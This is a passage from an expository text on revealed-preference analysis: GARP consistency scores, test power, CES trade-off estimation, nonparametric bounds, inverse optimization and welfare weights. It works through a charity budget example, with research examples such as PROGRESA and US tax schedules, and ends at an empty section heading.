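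*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) offers a more careful reading, defending the CCEI as a measure of cost efficiency. A score of 0.80 then means that there is some utility function under which the board could never have done better for less than 80 percent of what it spent. Echenique thinks this wording is accurate and recommends it, but it is a weaker claim than the one about waste.

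The score also doesn't show how often the board departed from its usual priorities. Echenique compares two consumers who switch between the same two conflicting sets of priorities. One follows the first set in nine periods out of ten and the other alternates, but both score 0.80. An assistant could tell them apart with the Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of the choices that satisfies GARP, which would be 0.9 for the first consumer and 0.5 for the second. For a charity with one strange year in ten, calculating this index also identifies the year to ask about. But it discards a whole year even when a tiny adjustment would have removed the conflict.

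### Whether the choices could have failed

Passing a test for stable priorities is informative only if someone with unstable priorities would probably have failed it. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper whose choices on ten trips pass the test to a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, likewise write that a pass could be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that the test's conditions are so weak that "almost anything goes".

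The usual way to tell these apart is to estimate how often someone choosing at random would fail the test. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, simulated consumers who spend their whole budget but pick a random point on the budget line. The share of them who violate GARP is the power of the test.

We can calculate the power by hand for the two-year example. The board could have afforded the year-one bundle in year two only if it spent no more than a third of its year-one money on food, which was then the cheaper program. It could have afforded the year-two bundle in year one only if it spent no more than a third of its year-two money on training. A random chooser meets each condition a third of the time and both a ninth of the time. Meeting both means failing the test, so the power is about 11 percent and a random chooser passes about 89 percent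 of the time. If the assistant also accepted any CCEI of at least 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested, a random chooser would pass 91 percent of the time.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten described the same quantity geometrically as a theory's area, the fraction of possible outcomes consistent with it. Here the area is 8/9. Selten measured a theory's predictive success by subtracting its area from the share of observed cases that fit it. If a board passes this two-year test, the theory of stable priorities scores only 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, because most possible choices would also have passed.

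The charity's single $1,000,000 budget cannot fail the test, because one choice can't conflict with itself. A longer series of budgets can't fail either if relative prices never change. For example, if prices and the total stay the same, the board could switch from 60 percent food, 30 percent training and 10 percent advocacy to 10, 30 and 60 and still pass. Each allocation was exactly affordable in the other year, so each is revealed to be at least as good as the other, but neither is revealed to be strictly better. The choices pass as if the board were indifferent between the two. An assistant could cause this problem by accident if it tests dollars instead of meals and training places, because every good then costs $1 every year.

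Uniformly random choice may also be the wrong comparison. A board that chose that way would put most of its money into advocacy as often as into food, and no real food charity does that. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) use a harder comparison, shuffling the person's own budget shares among the occasions. They reject the assumption that the person chooses at random only if the actual sequence is more consistent than nearly all the shuffled ones. This test needs a long record, because two years of choices can be shuffled into only one other order, and being more consistent than that one means very little.

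### Long ledgers and few years

An assistant may hope that a detailed ledger will make up for a short history, but extra detail makes the test weaker. Crawford and Tian prove that, for any fixed number of observations, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. If A is Selten's area and K is the number of goods, then

A ≥ 1 − C·e^(−cK)

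Here C depends only on the number of observations, and c is a positive constant that depends on how prices vary. The theorem assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that prices keep moving differently from one another as the number of goods grows.

The proof starts from Crawford and Tian's result that every loop has at least one unlikely arrow, which requires a bundle that leans heavily enough toward whatever was cheap in another year to have been affordable then. In the two-year example, food costs half as much in year one as in year two and training costs twice as much, so the average price ratio is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. The average is also 1.25 in the other direction, so an evenly spread bundle from either year would have been too expensive in the other. When there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money fairly evenly, just as most long runs of coin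 flips come out close to half heads, so few divisions lean far enough to complete a loop.

Splitting the charity's two programs into more lines shows the effect. If food and training each have 12 ledger lines, and the prices and number of years stay the same, a random chooser still fails only by putting no more than a third of the money into the cheaper program in both years. The chance of that in one year was 33 percent with two lines. With 24 lines it is about 5 percent, because the random amounts on the 12 lines in each program tend to average out. The chance of failing in both years falls from 11 percent to about 0.2 percent, so a random chooser now passes about 99.8 percent of the time.

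To see how much this matters with realistic prices, Crawford and Tian measured price variation in grocery records from 2,100 Denver-area households, covering nearly a million transactions between 1993 and 1995. They then simulated random choosers who faced similar variation. With 10 observations, more than 90 percent of random choosers passed once there were 9 goods, more than 95 percent passed once there were 11, and 99.96 percent passed with 24. With 20 observations, it took 13 goods for more than 90 percent to pass and 15 for more than 95 percent. Even with 50 observations, 95 percent passed at 20 goods.

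Gauthier and colleagues ask how many observations are enough to detect a departure from stable preferences. They prove that a large enough random sample of prices will reveal any given departure, provided that choices change smoothly with prices. But the number of observations their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of goods. They describe their results as mainly showing what is possible, since applying them requires knowing how sharply a person's choices respond to prices.

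Grouping the goods restores some of the test's power. Under weak separability, the way the board divides its food money among rice, beans and fuel doesn't depend on how many training places it buys. Under the stronger assumption of additive separability, the board's total utility is the sum of a separate score for each group. Choices must then satisfy GARP within each smaller group of goods as well as overall, so they can fail in more ways. Crawford and Tian simulated both assumptions with 24 goods and 10 observations.

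| Grouping | Random choosers who pass, weak separability | Random choosers who pass, additive separability |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of eight | At most 73% | 66% |
| Six groups of four | At most 7% | 0.5% |

The figures for weak separability are upper limits because Crawford and Tian checked only necessary conditions for it. The exact test is too slow to run on large problems.

The extra power comes from an extra assumption, which makes a failure harder to interpret. If the charity's choices pass as a whole but fail within six groups, the board may still have stable priorities that cut across the groups. For example, spending on cold storage might support both food distribution and a catering course.

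A charity might well have 200 ledger lines and five annual budgets. That record would almost certainly pass the test however the board had divided its money, so the assistant shouldn't cite the pass as evidence of stable priorities. It would do better to combine the lines into a few programs that the board discusses, measure each in meals, places or campaigns, and simulate boards that face the same prices but choose at random. If most of the simulated boards also pass, the assistant should say that the record is too short to test.

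### How consistent people are

Experimenters avoid most of these problems by offering few goods, many choices and prices that vary widely. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) ran an online experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. Participants divided points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. They knew the computer would pick one account at random and pay only the points in it.

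The average CCEI was 0.881 for real participants and 0.659 for 25,000 simulated random choosers. Every random chooser violated GARP, so the test had the maximum power on Bronars's measure. Choi and colleagues found that 22.8 percent of participants had no violations and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95. Most people were therefore much more consistent than chance, but perfect consistency was uncommon even in this simple task with two accounts. It was rarer still with three accounts, where *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20 of 154 participants, or 13 percent, satisfied GARP exactly. It would therefore be quite ordinary for an assistant to find one small loop in a director's choices.

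Choi and colleagues argue that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. Among people with similar incomes and education, those who scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. If they are right about this general ability, an assistant that found its principal consistent in one area could expect consistency in others.

Later work gives reason to doubt that. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, invited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 choices much like the Dutch ones, and compared the results with two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases. The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but each person's two scores were essentially uncorrelated. Even within the supermarket, a customer's scores from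 different years were only weakly related. Scores on different tasks within a second experiment were more closely related, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.41. Consistency seems to depend a good deal on the setting, so a director's consistent spending is weak evidence that they will also divide their time consistently.

Chen and colleagues also applied the shuffling test that Cherchye and colleagues developed. They could distinguish 77 percent of participants in the experiment from random choosers, but only 23 percent of supermarket shoppers, even though the shoppers' average score was slightly higher. A score of 0.95 can therefore be strong evidence of stable preferences in one record and almost none in another. One likely reason is that many shoppers spend roughly the same share on meat every month, so shuffling their shares barely changes the score.

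### What a pass leaves open

A board that kept the same budget shares every year would pass the test perfectly, whatever happened to prices. Constant shares are the best choice under a standard utility function called Cobb–Douglas, so they can never produce a loop. But a treasurer who copied last year's percentages into this year's spreadsheet would produce the same record. Choi and colleagues similarly note that some of their participants may have satisfied GARP by following a simple rule to avoid a difficult calculation, in which case the ranking their choices reveal may not be their real one.

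Choices can also be consistent without being sensible. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds would have had a perfect CCEI. Since the two accounts were equally likely to pay, that person would often have received fewer points than the other account offered for the same chance of winning. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the score. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

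Andrews applies the same distinction to AI systems and proposes using tests such as GARP to evaluate and train them. In research that Andrews cites, OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on budget tasks, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent system can still pursue terrible objectives, so other tests remain necessary. An assistant likewise needs evidence besides a high score, such as meeting minutes or a conversation with the director, before it treats the charity's spending pattern as one the board endorses.

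Even when the board endorses its choices, passing GARP may not help the assistant predict how the board will divide its next budget. If the board that bought (60, 20) and then (20, 60) has $100,000 in year three, and a pallet and a place each cost $1,500, it can afford neither of its earlier bundles. No arrow can then lead from year three back to either earlier year, so nothing the board buys can create a loop. All food, all training and every mixture are equally consistent with the record. To predict anything about year three, the assistant has to assume more about the shape of the board's priorities than GARP requires.

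## Estimating trade-offs from shares

To predict the board's next budget, or to decide where a $50,000 cut should fall, the assistant needs to know how much of one program the board would give up for more of another. It can't infer this from the shares alone, because boards with identical shares can make very different trade-offs and would react very differently if costs changed. Even if food gets twice as much money as training, the board may not value it twice as much.

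### What the last dollar shows

If the board could move any dollar between food and training, it valued the last dollar in each about equally. Suppose a meal costs $3 and a training place costs $3,000. The last $3,000 of the food budget bought 1,000 meals, so the board valued another 1,000 meals about as much as another training place. That is its trade-off rate, or marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one use it would give up for a little more of another.

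This calculation used the costs but not the shares. The shares determine only the quantities at which the rate applies, here 200,000 meals and 100 training places. If only ten places were left, the board might want 5,000 meals in return for giving up one. The training program's total value is the sum of what each place adds, from the first to the hundredth, but we can infer only the value of the last place from the budget.

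### A formula for the trade-off rate

To say anything about other budgets, we have to assume how the trade-off rate changes as the programs grow or shrink. A common choice is the constant-elasticity function, which Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, used to study how officials in Pakistan divide budgets:

u = [αx^ρ + (1−α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of food, y is the amount of training and u is the board's score for the combination. The weight on food, α, lies between 0 and 1. The other unknown, ρ, can be any number up to 1 and describes how well one program can replace the other. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, makes the score rise with both programs and double when both double.

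Under this formula, the amount of training that the board would give up for one more unit of food is

[α/(1−α)] · (y/x)^(1−ρ)

When the two programs are the same size, y/x is 1 and the rate is α/(1−α). With a weight of 0.8, a board that has equal amounts of both would give up four units of training for one of food. As the programs become unequal, ρ determines how fast the rate changes.

If ρ is 1, the rate never changes. The programs are perfect substitutes, and the board puts all its money into whichever gives more per dollar. At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches 0 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, under which shares stay constant even when costs change. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the programs become perfect complements. Only the smaller one affects the score, so the board keeps them equal in size.

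The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), expresses ρ in terms of behavior. If food becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to training, the principal buys about σ percent less food relative to training. The function is called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ is the same at every budget.

### Three boards with the same budget

The charity's board gave $600,000 to food and $300,000 to training, with advocacy held at $100,000. If we measure both programs in units that cost $1,000, the board bought 600 units of food and 300 of training. Its trade-off rate must equal the ratio of unit costs, which is 1, so α/(1−α) = 2^(1−ρ). This equation has two unknowns, so every value of ρ has a weight α that fits the budget perfectly.

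Suppose the cost of a unit of food then doubles, while the board still has $900,000 for the two programs.

| ρ | σ | Weight α on food | Food's share after its cost doubles | Units of food | Units of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 | 50% | 225 | 450 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 67% | 300 | 300 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 74% | 332 | 235 |

Before the change, these boards' budgets were indistinguishable. Afterward, the third spends about $215,000 more on food than the first. The first moves money into training because training is now better value, while the third spends more on food to limit the loss of meals.

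We can derive the new shares in four steps, writing px and py for the unit costs of food and training:

1. Set the trade-off rate equal to px/py.
2. Solve for the ratio of quantities, which gives x/y = g · (px/py)^(−1/(1−ρ)), where g = [α/(1−α)]^(1/(1−ρ)).
3. Multiply by px/py to get the ratio of food spending to training spending, g · (px/py)^(−ρ/(1−ρ)).
4. Turn that ratio into food's share of the money, g/(g + (px/py)^(ρ/(1−ρ))).

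In all three rows, g is 2 because the original spending ratio was 2. With ρ = 0.5 and a cost ratio of 2, food's share is 2/(2 + 2), or 50 percent.

Naseer and colleagues print the exponent in the last step with the opposite sign, as ρ/(ρ−1). With that exponent, the first board would raise food's share to 80 percent when food became more expensive. This contradicts their correct statement that a positive ρ shifts spending toward whatever becomes cheaper. The printed exponent would be right if the cost ratio were inverted.

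The assistant can also estimate these parameters from how the shares respond to a change in costs. Suppose food's share fell from 66.7 to 60 percent after its cost doubled, so the ratio of food spending to training spending fell from 2 to 1.5. Under the formula, doubling food's relative cost multiplies this ratio by 2^(1−σ). Setting that factor equal to 1.5/2, or 0.75, gives σ = 1.42, ρ = 0.29 and α = 0.62. This works only if the board's priorities did not change between the two years and nothing else affected the split.

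Estimating ρ also takes a large change in costs. If food had become only 5 percent more expensive, the three boards would have given it 65.6, 66.7 and 67.2 percent of the money. The gap between the first and the third is about $15,000, a fifth of what the charity pays for one training class. A board that can only add or drop whole classes might not respond at all, so an assistant will rarely learn much about ρ from ordinary inflation.

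With data on more programs and years, a computer can fit the parameters. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) describes an algorithm that starts with a guess at the parameters, finds the cheapest purchase that would have been at least as good as the actual one under that guess, and then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference in cost. On simulated choices without noise, it recovered the true parameters when given the right formula. With only the charity's single budget, though, the difference would be zero for all three rows of the table, so the algorithm could not distinguish them.

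### What the weights don't settle

Even a well-estimated α depends on the units, so it doesn't rank the board's priorities. If the assistant counts food in $10,000 truckloads but still counts training in units of $1,000, the first board's weight on food rises from 0.59 to 0.82 and the third board's falls from 0.80 to 0.29, though neither board's preferences have changed. Only the Cobb–Douglas board keeps the same weight. An assistant that reports a weight should also give the units, and it shouldn't take a weight above one half to mean that food matters more. The weight also combines how much the board cares about a result with how well it expects the program to achieve it.

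The formula also doesn't reliably show which program the board would least want to lose entirely. For the board with ρ = 0.5, losing all the training would be as bad as shrinking both programs to 44 percent of their size, and losing all the food would be as bad as shrinking both to 11 percent. For the other two boards, losing either program would be as bad as losing both. These conclusions deserve little confidence because they apply the formula to budgets very far from any the boards have chosen.

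A more practical problem with the director's request is that, if costs stay the same, the formula gives every program the same percentage cut, whatever α and ρ are. The trade-off rate depends only on the ratio of the two programs, so the board's best shares are the same at any total. With all three programs included, a $50,000 cut would take $30,000 from food, $15,000 from training and $5,000 from advocacy.

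That answer comes from the choice of formula rather than from the board's choices. The formula would not fit Böhm-Bawerk's farmer, who stopped feeding the pigeons instead of cutting every use by a fifth. To learn how the board handles cuts, the assistant needs data from a year in which the total changed. It could then use a formula with a minimum amount for each program, which allows uneven cuts but has more unknowns to estimate from the same few budgets.

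### How senior officials in Pakistan divide budgets

An experiment can vary costs far more than a charity's suppliers do. Naseer and colleagues recruited senior civil servants from a training course required for promotion. Of the 1,371 officials invited, 929 completed at least eight of ten rounds. Each official first picked two national priorities from a list of nine that included education, health, and law and order. The computer changed the relative cost of the two each round, and the official divided imaginary money between them. The researchers told officials to choose the best allocation for the country, not for their own department.

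The choices were fairly consistent, with an average CCEI of 0.981, compared with 0.906 for simulated random choosers. But ten rounds make a weak test, and Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few to detect people who are not maximizing anything. The main results imply that at least a quarter of the random choosers scored a perfect 1, while an appendix gives the figure as 6.7 percent.

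They also measured how closely the choices fit the constant-elasticity formula. The officials' average score was 0.898, compared with 0.801 for simulated choosers who satisfied GARP perfectly but followed no particular formula. The formula therefore describes the officials better than it describes consistent choosers in general. However, a tenth of the officials scored 0.77 or less, and the estimates of ρ for them may mean little.

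Most weights were close to one half, and only 10 percent of officials gave either priority a weight above 0.72. But Naseer and colleagues had too few choices per person to estimate α and ρ together, so they used each official's average share of units as the weight. This causes little error near an even split, because an official who divides the money equally at equal costs has a weight of 0.5 whatever ρ is. For someone who favors one priority by two to one, the true weight could be anywhere in the range shown for the three boards, and an error in α would also distort the estimate of ρ.

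Subject to that caution, 81 percent of the officials had a negative ρ, meaning they treated their two priorities as complements. The median ρ was −1.07, close to that of the third board in the table. About 11 percent treated their priorities as nearly perfect complements, while another tenth had a ρ of 0.58 or more and readily moved money toward whichever priority was cheaper.

A rough check without the formula supports the same conclusion. If the computer drew the budget lines evenly from the permitted range, an official who always split the money in half would have received about 66 percent of their units from the cheaper priority. The median official received 56 percent. Most officials therefore gave up some units to keep the two priorities closer to equal.

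Naseer and colleagues conclude that officials think development needs several inputs at once. That is plausible, but the money was imaginary, so the officials may also have divided it evenly because this looked fair and they had nothing to lose. The researchers admit that the stakes were hypothetical and that they could not link the choices to the officials' real decisions.

Education shows the difference between naming a priority and funding it. It was by far the most popular choice, picked by 63 percent of officials, but those who picked it gave it only 46 percent of their units on average, the lowest average of the nine.

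Age, sex, education and department did not predict how readily people traded one priority for another, so an assistant could not have guessed an official's ρ from a personnel file. Police officers were somewhat more likely to choose law and order, and women were more likely to choose underrepresentation. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had already found that preferences varied greatly in an experiment on generosity. Some participants wanted the largest total, some cared most about whoever had least, and some were perfectly selfish. The charity's assistant therefore can't assume that a typical value of ρ will fit the board.

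### Bounds that need no formula

An assistant can avoid choosing a formula if it accepts a range instead of a single number. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to recover preferences and forecast choices this way.

Suppose the charity has a surplus to spend at the end of each year. In year one the surplus is $60,000. A pallet of food and a training place each cost $1,000, and the board buys 60 training places. In year two the surplus is $90,000. A pallet still costs $1,000 but a training place costs $1,500, and the board buys 90 pallets.

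In year one the board chose 60 places when it could have bought 60 pallets, so it valued the places at least as much. In year two it chose 90 pallets when it could have bought 60 places, so it valued the pallets at least as much. If its priorities are stable and it prefers more to less, 60 places are worth between 60 and 90 pallets to it.

Varian's method extends this reasoning to combinations the board has never bought. For each one, it finds every set of prices at which the board could have bought that combination without creating a loop with its earlier choices. If the combination would be revealed preferred to some alternative at all those prices, the method ranks it above the alternative. Repeating this gives upper and lower bounds on an indifference curve, the line of combinations the board likes equally well.

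*Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2016) shows that the method assumes convex preferences, an assumption missing from Varian's statement of it. Preferences are convex if a mixture of any two combinations is at least as good as the worse of the two.

Suppose the charity's director is considering two proposals for the surplus, one for 31 pallets and 41 places and the other for 4 pallets and 55 places. The second would have cost $59,000 in year one, but the board chose 60 places instead, so it preferred those 60 places to the second proposal. The first proposal contains slightly more of everything than a mixture of two-thirds of the year-one purchase and one-third of the year-two purchase. If the board likes mixtures, it must prefer the first proposal.

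But the board may prefer doing one thing on a large scale to doing two on a small one. A score of x² + y² fits this preference, and both of the board's purchases were the best it could afford by that score. The first proposal scores 2,642 and the second 3,041, so such a board would prefer the second, and the method would have predicted the wrong choice.

Halevy and colleagues propose looser bounds that assume only that more is better. With these bounds, the assistant can't rank the two proposals. It could ask the director to choose between them, since a direct comparison can show whether the board likes mixtures, which budget choices can't.

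*Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2001) derives the tightest such bounds and shows that knowing how purchases change as total spending grows makes revealed-preference tests more powerful. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) warn that Varian's approach may reveal little about people who are not maximizing any single utility, even though no two of their choices conflict.

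### Finding every objective that fits

In inverse optimization, we know the limits and the choice, and look for the objectives that would have made that choice the best one. This reverses ordinary optimization, where we look for the best choice given a known objective and limits.

Suppose the board values every unit of food at w and every unit of training at 1 − w, however many it already has. A unit of either costs $1,000, the board has $900,000, and the warehouse can handle at most 600 units of food. The board fills the warehouse with 600 units of food and spends the rest on 300 units of training, which is an optimal plan for any w from 0.5 to 1. If the assistant didn't know about the warehouse limit, it would conclude that w was exactly 0.5, since otherwise the board should have put all its money into one program.

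A change in cost would narrow the range for w, but ten more years of the same choice under the same limits would not. If a unit of food rises to $1,500, food is the better use of a dollar only when w/1.5 is greater than 1 − w, which means w is above 0.6. So w must be at least 0.6 if the board still fills the warehouse, and at most 0.6 if it switches entirely to training.

Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove the general version for linear problems like this one. When the best choice is unique, it lies at a corner where several limits meet, and a range of objectives makes that corner the best choice. Repeating the observation cannot shrink the range. In statistical terms, the objective is not identified, meaning no amount of such data could single it out.

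In their simulations with ten variables, increasing the number of noisy observations from 10 to 10,000 cut the typical error in estimating the decision from 1.5 to 0.06, but did not improve the estimate of the objective. The estimated objective remained almost unrelated to the true one, with a median similarity between 0.07 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

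Ahmadi and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of objectives instead of picking one, but with a short record even the range can miss the true objective. They tested their method on four to seven observations, about as many as a charity's recent budgets would provide. When the true decision was at a corner, the basic method's range contained the true objective in at most 6 percent of cases, because noise usually moved the estimated decision slightly off the corner, to a point that fewer objectives fit. Adding a second step that moves the estimate back to a nearby corner recovered the true decision, and with it the full range, in 98 to 100 percent of cases with very little noise, but in only 11 to 15 percent with heavy noise.

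Varied conditions help in principle, but they don't guarantee a good estimate. In *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025) simulated investors who divided money among ten assets, then tried to recover each investor's priorities from 100 portfolios. They prove that the investor's parameters are identified if market conditions vary enough that different limits restrict the investor's choices at different times. Yet their estimates of risk aversion, whose true values ran from 1 to 10, were too high by 4.3 on average, and their 95 percent confidence intervals never contained the true value.

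Cha and colleagues' estimates of sensitivity to trading costs had an average error of −0.26, which is large when the true values ran from 0 to 0.5, although they describe the estimates as accurate. In a second test, with sudden changes in costs or volatility, the intervals for trading costs contained the true value only about a third of the time. The investors in both tests also followed the assumed formula exactly, which the charity's board presumably does not.

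With real people, the assistant can at least check the result by asking. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied 70 production plans from a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products. After interviewing a planner, they listed seven possible goals, such as keeping stock within target ranges and avoiding gaps in production. They then looked for the weights on these goals that made the actual plans closest to optimal, and took the results back to an expert planner.

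The estimated weight on the cost of holding stock was zero, even though this was the only cost with a known price. The planner confirmed that nobody calculates this cost when planning, but explained that it still matters and that planners control it indirectly through the target ranges. An assistant that concluded from the zero that planners don't care about this cost would have been wrong, because the weight on one goal can include the importance of another. The planner also agreed that running short is worse than having too much stock.

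Other inferences failed. The weights suggested that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start, but the planner said any preference would go the other way. The weights also suggested that planners balance gaps in production against stock levels, but they almost never stop the plant on purpose. The plans contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain, and the method produced a light penalty on gaps because a heavy one would have made those plans look like mistakes.

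## Separating what is valued from what works

A program may get a large share of the budget because the board cares most about the people it serves, or because the board thinks money does the most good there. A weight estimated from the budget combines these two reasons, and an assistant needs to tell them apart as soon as costs or results change. If the charity funds a rural food site only because the site is cheap to run, the board would probably want to move the money when costs there rise, but it might keep paying if it cares especially about rural families.

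### What one choice shows

Suppose the charity can spend $10,000 at one of two food sites. The money would help 40 clients at the rural site or 20 at the city site, and each client would benefit about equally. Let w_r and w_c stand for how much the board counts a given benefit to a rural client and to a city client. Economists call these welfare weights. If the board chooses the rural site, then

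40 × w_r ≥ 20 × w_c, so w_r ≥ 0.5 × w_c

The choice shows only that a rural client counts for at least half as much as a city client. The board may favor rural clients, treat everyone equally, or favor city clients by up to two to one. A principal reveals more about whom they favor by picking the option that helps fewer people. If the board had chosen the city site, for example, a city client would have to count for at least twice as much as a rural one.

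Further choices can narrow the range. Suppose fuel prices rise the next year, so that $10,000 would help only 12 rural clients, and the board switches to the city site. Then 20 × w_c ≥ 12 × w_r, so a rural client counts for at most 1.67 times as much as a city client. Together, the two choices put the ratio between 0.5 and 1.67, a range that still includes equal treatment.

If some clients gain more than others, the assistant has to know how much each one gains as well as how many there are. The gain is usually the hardest part to measure. A food parcel may do twice as much good for a family that lives 40 miles from a supermarket as for a family in the city. In that case the first choice shows only that a given benefit to a rural client counts for at least a quarter as much as the same benefit to a city client.

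### Mexico's PROGRESA program

In 1997, Mexico's government began paying cash to poor households through a program called PROGRESA. Within poor communities, it ranked households by a poverty score that took account of income, occupation, housing, indigenous languages and other characteristics. Indigenous households ranked well ahead of otherwise similar ones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, asked whether the ranking favored these households or whether they simply gained more from the money. Their method has four steps:

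1. Measure what the program did. The government had chosen at random which villages would join first, so 320 of the 506 villages in the trial joined in 1998 and the other 186 waited until 2000. By comparing the two groups, the researchers could estimate the effects on consumption per person, young children's sick days and older children's absences from school.
2. Work out how these effects varied with a household's characteristics, and use the pattern to predict the gains of each of 7,767 households.
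3. Write the value of helping a household as w × (β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + β₃Δ₃ + α). The Δs are the predicted changes in the three outcomes, and each β is the weight on one outcome. The household's welfare weight is w, and α is the value of giving it the transfer whatever the measured effects.
4. Find the weights that make the actual ranking most likely. The model treats the ranking as a series of picks, as if the government had taken the top household from the whole list, then the next from those remaining, and so on. Households with higher values tend to come earlier, but the model allows for mistakes.

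The fourth step can separate all these weights only if some characteristic changes how much a household gains without changing how much the program cares about that household. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. Without it, favoritism could explain any ranking, because we could always say that the program favored whoever came first and ignored gains. When the condition holds, we can compare households that would gain different amounts but that the program has no reason to favor over each other. If those that would gain more usually rank higher, the ranking is consistent with the program caring about gains.

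Björkegren and colleagues used fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. These details helped predict the gains, and the researchers assumed the program would not favor a family because of them.

The charity's training course might offer a similar comparison. Suppose applicants who live on a bus route are more likely to finish the course, and the board has no other reason to prefer them. If it admits them ahead of otherwise similar applicants, it probably cares about completion. But if people on the bus route are also poorer, the board may be admitting them because they are poor. Björkegren and colleagues warn that their method can attribute a choice to concern for some result when the real reason was concern for people in need.

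On average, the program raised consumption by about 16 percent and reduced sick days slightly, but it hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose considerably more in indigenous households than in others. The table shows how the ranking treated households, alongside the welfare weights it implies once we account for their gains. It also includes weights from a survey of Mexican residents. A figure of 1 means the characteristic makes no difference.

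| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| One more household member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

Björkegren and colleagues found that indigenous households ranked 61 log points higher than others, but their implied welfare weight was 17 log points lower. Indigenous households gained so much more from the program that equal welfare weights would have raised their advantage to 199 log points. Differences in gains explained much less of the priority given to poorer, larger and less educated households.

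The evidence that the ranking did not strongly favor indigenous households is better than the evidence that it slightly disfavored them. Their implied weight became positive when the researchers valued consumption in pesos instead of proportionally, or when they used only a list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases, it was still smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. When the researchers left out consumption, the implied weights were close to the raw ranking. An assistant that measured the wrong outcome could therefore mistake a response to need or effectiveness for favoritism.

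### Whether the program trusted families' choices

Björkegren and colleagues also tested for paternalism, which here means valuing outcomes differently from the households themselves. Families decide how to divide extra cash between food, savings and their children's needs. If the government trusted those decisions, it would care how much a family had to spend but not what the family spent it on, and the extra weight on consumption would be zero. The estimated weight was clearly positive, and the test strongly rejected the hypothesis of no paternalism.

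VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that the program's designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children. But the test assumes that extra money was worth the same to every household. If the families who spent most of the transfer were also those who needed cash most, they could have ranked first even if the government trusted their choices completely.

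According to the estimates, 55 percent of the program's value came from simply giving the transfer, about 45 percent from higher consumption, and less than 1 percent from health and schooling. The program's documents emphasized health and education. But the health and schooling share depends on how much the program changed these outcomes as well as on their weights, and the estimates of those weights were imprecise, so the low figure doesn't prove that the designers were insincere.

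In 2023, the researchers surveyed 429 residents of Mexico about which households should receive help and which results mattered most. The researchers describe the residents' values as similar to those implied by the ranking, and the two mostly agree in direction. But the residents came much closer to treating everyone equally and slightly favored indigenous households. They also gave children's health more weight than they expected parents to give it, and their answers to separate questions supported some paternalism. The survey took place about 25 years after the program began, so it is weak evidence of what the program's designers wanted.

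### Welfare weights in a tax schedule

Economists also infer welfare weights from tax schedules. If nobody changed their behavior in response to taxes, a $1 tax cut would cost the government $1 whoever received it. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates the actual costs from 2012 American tax returns and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes. A $1 cut for top earners costs about $0.65, because lower rates lead them to report more income, which the government taxes. Giving $1 to low earners through a tax credit costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive more of the credit.

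If the government considers its schedule the best available, it must value a dollar for a low earner 1.15/0.65, or about 1.77, times as much as a dollar for a top earner. If the ratio were higher, the government should have redistributed more, and if it were lower, it should have redistributed less. The same reasoning showed that the last dollar of food and the last dollar of training were equally valuable to the charity's board.

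Hendren uses the weights mainly to measure economic efficiency, and they don't show that any legislator held these values. The weights also depend on how people respond to taxes. A legislator who thought top earners would not respond at all would put the cost of a $1 tax cut for that group at the full $1, and the same schedule would then imply a ratio of only 1.15.

### Inferring an agency's criterion

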